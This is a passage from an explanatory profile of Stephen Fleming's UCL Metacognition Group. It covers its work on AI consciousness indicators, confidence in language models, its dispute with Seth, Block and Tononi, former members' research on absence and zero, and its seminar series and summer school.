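A 2023 report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, took this approach. Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led its 19 authors, who included Fleming. They assumed for the sake of argument that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and drew 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories. Four came from higher-order theories. The one closest to Fleming's work is metacognitive monitoring that separates reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another requires a system to use the results of that monitoring to update its beliefs and guide its actions. Reporting that it is "80 per cent sure" wouldn't be enough for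 a chatbot to meet these conditions, since it could have picked up the phrase from its training text.

The authors concluded that none of the systems they examined was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. The first conclusion covers systems from 2023 and provides little evidence about current ones. Fleming also co-wrote the successor paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. It treats the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower one's confidence that a system is conscious, rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

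Meanwhile, the group studied public views on AI consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 Americans in 2023 and published the results in 2024. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had subjective experience, and people who used it more tended to attribute more experience to it. Chatbots were much less capable at the time of the survey, and fewer people used them.

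In a 2025 experiment with 410 people, Colombatto, the philosopher Jonathan Birch and Fleming found strong evidence against the idea that people trust a chatbot more if they think it is conscious. Participants made decisions and could revise them after seeing a language model's advice. Those who thought the model intelligent followed its advice more, but those who credited it with feelings and experiences followed it, if anything, less.

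Fleming has also helped to test confidence in language models directly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), which he wrote with Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind and others, describes experiments in which a model answered a question, received advice presented as coming from another model, and answered again. The researchers sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes hid it, whereas they could not hide a first answer from a person who remembered giving it.

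Language models that could see their first answer became more confident in it and less willing to change it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. In Fleming and Daw's model, it is rational to treat one's own choice as some evidence that it was right, so a boost in confidence isn't always a mistake. But the language models' response to criticism departed from Bayes' rule. The experiment used Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and newer models may behave differently.

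Other researchers now use the group's ideas in similar tests. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which cites Fleming and Lau, includes 453 questions that a model answers before rating its confidence. The score depends on how accurate that confidence is, not on whether the answer was right. Good results on such tests would be evidence of metacognition, one possible ingredient of consciousness.

### Fleming's disagreement with Seth, Block and Tononi

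Experts disagree about whether AI could be conscious. *AI and Consciousness*, a philosophical overview, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. Prominent sceptics include the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. In 2026 they and Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, argued in *Nature* that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it gets. They want researchers to assume this by default and treat AI accordingly.

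Their case has three parts. One is that intelligence and consciousness are different, so progress in one is not a sign of progress in the other. Fluent language makes this easy to forget. People readily imagine a mind behind a chatbot, but not behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

They also challenge computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Critics of that view often point out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

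Finally, they appeal to theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Seth defends one at length in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. However, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critic's essay, notes that Seth is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive".

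In *Unconscious by default?*, a blog post of 1 December, Fleming (2026) replies mainly to the first part. He objects that the three define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that it includes anything a cognitive scientist could measure in an AI system. They could then set aside any such capacity as more intelligence, however closely it resembled human consciousness, and their definition would settle the question before anyone ran an experiment.

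Fleming points out that research on human consciousness has progressed by comparing conscious with unconscious processing. It has identified functions that seem to go with consciousness, including metacognition and the wide availability of information in the brain. He thinks researchers still have to find out whether those functions need biology. He and Shea made this point in a 2026 commentary on Seth's article. They found it arbitrary to suspect that consciousness depends on overlooked biological details without suspecting the same of planning or imagination. If researchers did identify the crucial details, engineers might be able to reproduce them in silicon.

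Fleming's objection about definitions is a good one, but in the post he doesn't try to answer the other two parts of the *Nature* argument, and the sceptics have a reasonable reply to his objection. Researchers who study people assume that their subjects are conscious, and use the subjects' reports to find out when and how. They can't assume this of a machine, so a function that accompanies consciousness in humans might occur without it in AI. Fleming accepts that appearances can mislead. He compares some signs of consciousness in chatbots to Escher's impossible staircases, which look convincing until examined closely, and thinks that good tests could expose them.

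Fleming is closer to his opponents on how to treat AI than one might expect from their dispute. Seth, Block and Tononi worry that people who see AI as conscious will divert concern from humans and other animals. Fleming suggests that moral status may depend on features of living things, such as their frailty and their need to keep their bodies in balance, rather than on consciousness. People could then come to accept that an AI system has the functions we associate with consciousness without owing it moral concern.

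He offers this as a possibility and doesn't argue for it in detail. Many philosophers think moral concern depends on whether a being can suffer. On their view, a machine that could suffer would deserve concern even if it had no body to maintain, so they would still need to know whether a machine was conscious.

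## Who has worked in the group, and what did they do next?

Junior members led much of the group's research, and three of the seven people in this table now run their own groups. The table is selective and leaves out collaborators from other labs.

| Member | Role in the group | Subject | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricia Seow | Research assistant, 2015–16 | Confidence and mental health | Unconfirmed |
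| Dan Bang | Postdoc, 2016–19 | Confidence in oneself and others | Associate professor, Aarhus University |
| Matan Mazor | Doctoral student, 2017–21 | Judging that something is absent | Research fellow, All Souls College, Oxford |
| Nadine Dijkstra | Postdoctoral fellow from October 2019 | Imagination and perception | Head of the Imagine Reality Lab, UCL |
| Nadim Atiya | Postdoc, 2019–20 | Metacognition and symptoms of mental illness | Unconfirmed |
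| Benjy Barnett | Doctoral student, then postdoc, until about 2025 | Absence and the number zero | Postdoc, Birkbeck, University of London |
| Sucharit Katyal | Postdoc, dates unconfirmed | Training people's metacognition | Researcher, University of Copenhagen |

The dates for Seow and Atiya come from Academic Tree, which users can edit. Atiya's are more reliable because the Max Planck UCL Centre's *Alumni* page also lists his departure as autumn 2020. He worked there with Fleming, Dolan and the computational psychiatrist Quentin Huys. Seow was later joint first author of the 2018 study that linked psychiatric symptoms to shifts in confidence.

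The other first author was Marion Rouault. She gave UCL's Institute of Neurology as her affiliation for a talk on her doctoral and later work, *Metacognitive signals for learning and decision-making*, and wrote two further papers with Fleming on how confidence in single answers builds up into self-belief. She was probably a postdoc in the group, but her exact post is unconfirmed. She is now a researcher at France's national research centre, the CNRS, and a principal investigator at the Brain and Spine Institute in Paris. Clara Colombatto, who ran the survey on ChatGPT with Fleming, is an assistant professor in Canada, according to the University of Waterloo's page *Clara Colombatto*. Her membership of the group is unconfirmed, so she is best treated as a co-author.

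### Two postdocs who started their own labs

Dijkstra has stayed closest to the group. She did a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, then came to UCL to work with both Fleming and Peter Kok, another neuroscientist at the imaging centre. She funded her post with her own fellowships, first a Dutch one and then a Marie Curie fellowship from the European Commission, according to an older version of her *CV*.

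She set up the Imagine Reality Lab in 2024, according to The Transmitter's *Rising Stars of Neuroscience* (2025), which named her one of 25 promising early-career researchers. In September 2024 she won a Starting Grant of about €1.5 million from the European Research Council, according to Wired-Gov's *UCL academics awarded European Research Council Starting Grants* (2024). The grant, which is separate from Fleming's own European award, funds MonitoringReality, a project on how the brain tells imagination from perception. The plan includes brain stimulation as well as scanning, so the project could provide the causal test that her 2025 study lacked.

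Her lab is in the same department as Fleming's group, and the two still publish together. A UCL paper on imagery published since 2024 may therefore not be the Metacognition Group's work, even if Fleming is a co-author.

Dan Bang joined as a postdoc under Fleming in 2016. He had written his Oxford doctorate on confidence in individual and group decisions, and at UCL he kept studying how people use confidence socially. In 2019 he won a Sir Henry Wellcome Postdoctoral Fellowship, the scheme that had supported Fleming eight years earlier, and stayed at the imaging centre until 2023.

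Bang's work from those years includes *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others* (2022), written with Rani Moran, Nathaniel Daw and Fleming. Participants in a scanner bet on whether a perceptual decision was correct. The decision was either their own or that of one of three other players, who differed in ability. To bet well on another player, participants had to consider both the player's ability and the difficulty of the decision, because even a strong player can fail on a hard trial. Participants combined the two. This fits Fleming and Daw's 2017 proposal that people judge their own choices much as they judge other people's.

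Bang has been an associate professor at Aarhus in Denmark since 2023. His CV, Bang (2026), lists 10 million Danish kroner from the Lundbeck Foundation to study rapid dopamine and serotonin signals in the brains of conscious people. He began this work at UCL, and wrote a 2020 paper on the two chemicals during perceptual decisions with Fleming and Read Montague of Virginia Tech, among others. Montague is still one of his main collaborators.

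### How judging absence became a line of research

Matan Mazor wrote his thesis on "inference about absence", supervised by Fleming and the UCL neuroscientist Karl Friston. He started in 2017, three years before Fleming published HOSS, the model in which reporting awareness means inferring that perception contains something.

Seeing a set of keys on a desk is good evidence that they are there. Not seeing them is only good evidence that they are missing if one would have noticed them. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her keys are on the desk. She looks and doesn't see them. If the desk is tidy, she would have spotted them 90 per cent of the time, so

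chance that the keys are there = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If the desk is a mess and she would have spotted them only 30 per cent of the time, then

chance that the keys are there = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

She sees no keys in either case, but in one she thinks she would have been more likely to notice them if they were there. That belief is about herself as well as the desk. If she overestimates how well she notices details, she will stop looking too soon.

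In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025), Mazor argues that judging something to be absent depends on a self-model, a simplified picture of one's own mind that includes what one would see or remember in different situations. For example, a person can be sure that she has never met a film star because she would expect to remember it, but she can't be as sure about a former neighbour's cousin. Mazor draws on findings about perception, visual search and long-term memory, and argues against the view that people perceive absences directly.

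He had looked for traces of this in the brain during his doctorate, in an fMRI study with Friston and Fleming that appeared in *eLife* in 2020. In one task, participants decided whether a noisy display contained a striped patch, and in the other, they decided which way a visible patch tilted. The tasks were matched for difficulty, and participants rated their confidence in both. In the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, activity varied more with confidence when people judged the patch absent than when they judged it present. Activity at the very front of the brain had a curved relationship with confidence when people judged presence or absence, but not when they judged tilt.

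The temporoparietal junction helps people reason about other people's minds, so it is a plausible place to find a model of their own minds. But it is also involved in attention, and people may attend differently when they are searching for something that isn't there. The study shows that confidence in absence has a partly distinct basis in the brain, but not that this basis is a self-model.

Benjy Barnett extended the work on empty displays to the number zero. In a 2024 study in *Current Biology*, he and Fleming used MEG to record people's brain activity while they looked at numerals, including 0, and at sets of dots, including empty sets. The brain responds more similarly to numbers that are closer together, so if it treats zero as a number, its response to zero should be more like its response to one than to five.

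Barnett and Fleming found this for both empty sets and the numeral 0. Testing both was a good precaution. An empty display might resemble a single dot simply because both are nearly blank, but a printed 0 is no emptier than a printed 3. The similarity also carried over in part from dots to numerals, which suggests that some of the brain's code for zero doesn't depend on what the zero looks like.

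In their next paper, in November 2026, the pair reported that the brain has distinct representations for perceptual and numerical absence. This counts against the simplest version of an idea the earlier work might suggest, that the brain builds zero from whatever it uses to register that nothing is there.

By then both men had left the group. Barnett joined the neuroscientist Daniel Yon's Uncertainty Lab at Birkbeck in 2025, where he studies whether sharing another person's perspective changes what people see, according to the lab's *People* page. Mazor had also gone to Birkbeck, for a postdoc with Clare Press, before he moved to Oxford in 2023. He now has a group there, according to All Souls College's *Dr Matan Mazor*.

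Mazor has since widened the question from absence to other cases in which people have to imagine their own minds in a different state, such as pretending not to know something. To pretend well, a person has to work out what she would do without the information while still having it. Mazor describes firm limits on how well people can do this in the abstract of a talk at Birkbeck, *Self-models and counterfactual self-simulation*.

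### Nicholas Shea and the question of where metacognition comes from

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has collaborated with people in the group for more than a decade without being a member. In 2014 he was first author of a paper with Bang, Chris Frith and others on how metacognition helps people control decisions they make together. Bang hadn't yet come to UCL, and Fleming was not an author. Fleming and most of the same team later wrote *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), with the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes as lead author. It lists Shea's affiliations as the Institute of Philosophy in London and Oxford's philosophy faculty.

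The 2020 paper is about explicit metacognition, which people can report and use deliberately. Metacognition can also be automatic. Skilled typists, for example, slow down very slightly after hitting a wrong key, whether or not they can report the mistake. Heyes and colleagues propose that people learn much of their explicit metacognition from one another, whereas researchers have tended to assume that genes and individual experience mainly shape it.

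They divide the ability into three parts. People have to tell metacognitive feelings apart from other feelings, so that they don't mistake fear for doubt. They have to work out what the feelings mean. And they have to communicate them, for example by saying "I'm sure" or "I think I saw it".

The evidence is best for the second part. In one eyewitness experiment, participants took a recognition test in which some faces were brightly lit and others dimly lit. They were less accurate with the bright faces but more confident, presumably because those faces were easier to take in. People often treat ease as a sign that something is familiar or true, but this habit can change. When experimenters made false statements easy to read and true ones hard, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

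This shows that people can learn what a feeling of ease means, and teachers do warn pupils that a question with an obvious answer may be a trap. But people might also learn this alone, from their own mistakes. The paper's stronger claim is that useful ways of judging oneself spread through a culture because they work, much as useful genes spread through a population. Its authors accept that there is less evidence for this, partly because few people have looked for it. Bang and Fleming later co-wrote a 2022 study, led by Elisa van der Plas, that compared metacognition across cultures. Differences between cultures would fit the hypothesis but wouldn't establish the stronger claim, because they could arise without selection.

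Shea's more recent work with the group is also about what an ability is for and what would count as evidence for it. He, Dijkstra and Fleming wrote the 2026 paper on why brains need to tell imagination from reality, and he and Fleming wrote the commentary on Seth's view of machine consciousness.

### The Consciousness Club and the summer school

In the 1990s, Frith, who supervised Fleming's doctorate, organised a meeting called the Consciousness Club. Fleming and Dijkstra now host a revival of it for neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers around London, with plenty of time for discussion. Anyone can join the mailing list.

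MetaLab's *Consciousness Club* page lists nine talks between January and June 2027, and none of the speakers works in London. Their institutions include the Paris Brain Institute, Princeton and the Australian National University. The talks take place on Zoom, and the organisers shift the start time for some of the more distant speakers. They post recordings online if the speaker agrees.

The Leverhulme Trust supports the series. The money may come from Fleming's 2018 prize, but that connection is a guess.

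The summer school is smaller and closed to the public. UCL and PSL, a university in Paris, planned three, alternating teaching with discussion between researchers and students from the two cities. The second took place in Paris over three days in June 2022, according to Paris IAS's *Summer School on Consciousness and Metacognition 2022* (2022). Fleming organised it with Patrick Haggard of UCL, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of global workspace theory.

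The organisers thought that even degrees in cognitive science rarely taught the range of skills needed to study consciousness well. They also hoped that students would arrange research visits between the two cities and that labs would find future postdocs there. Fleming's own students had a chance to discuss their work with Dehaene. HOSS challenges his explanation of the brain's "ignition".
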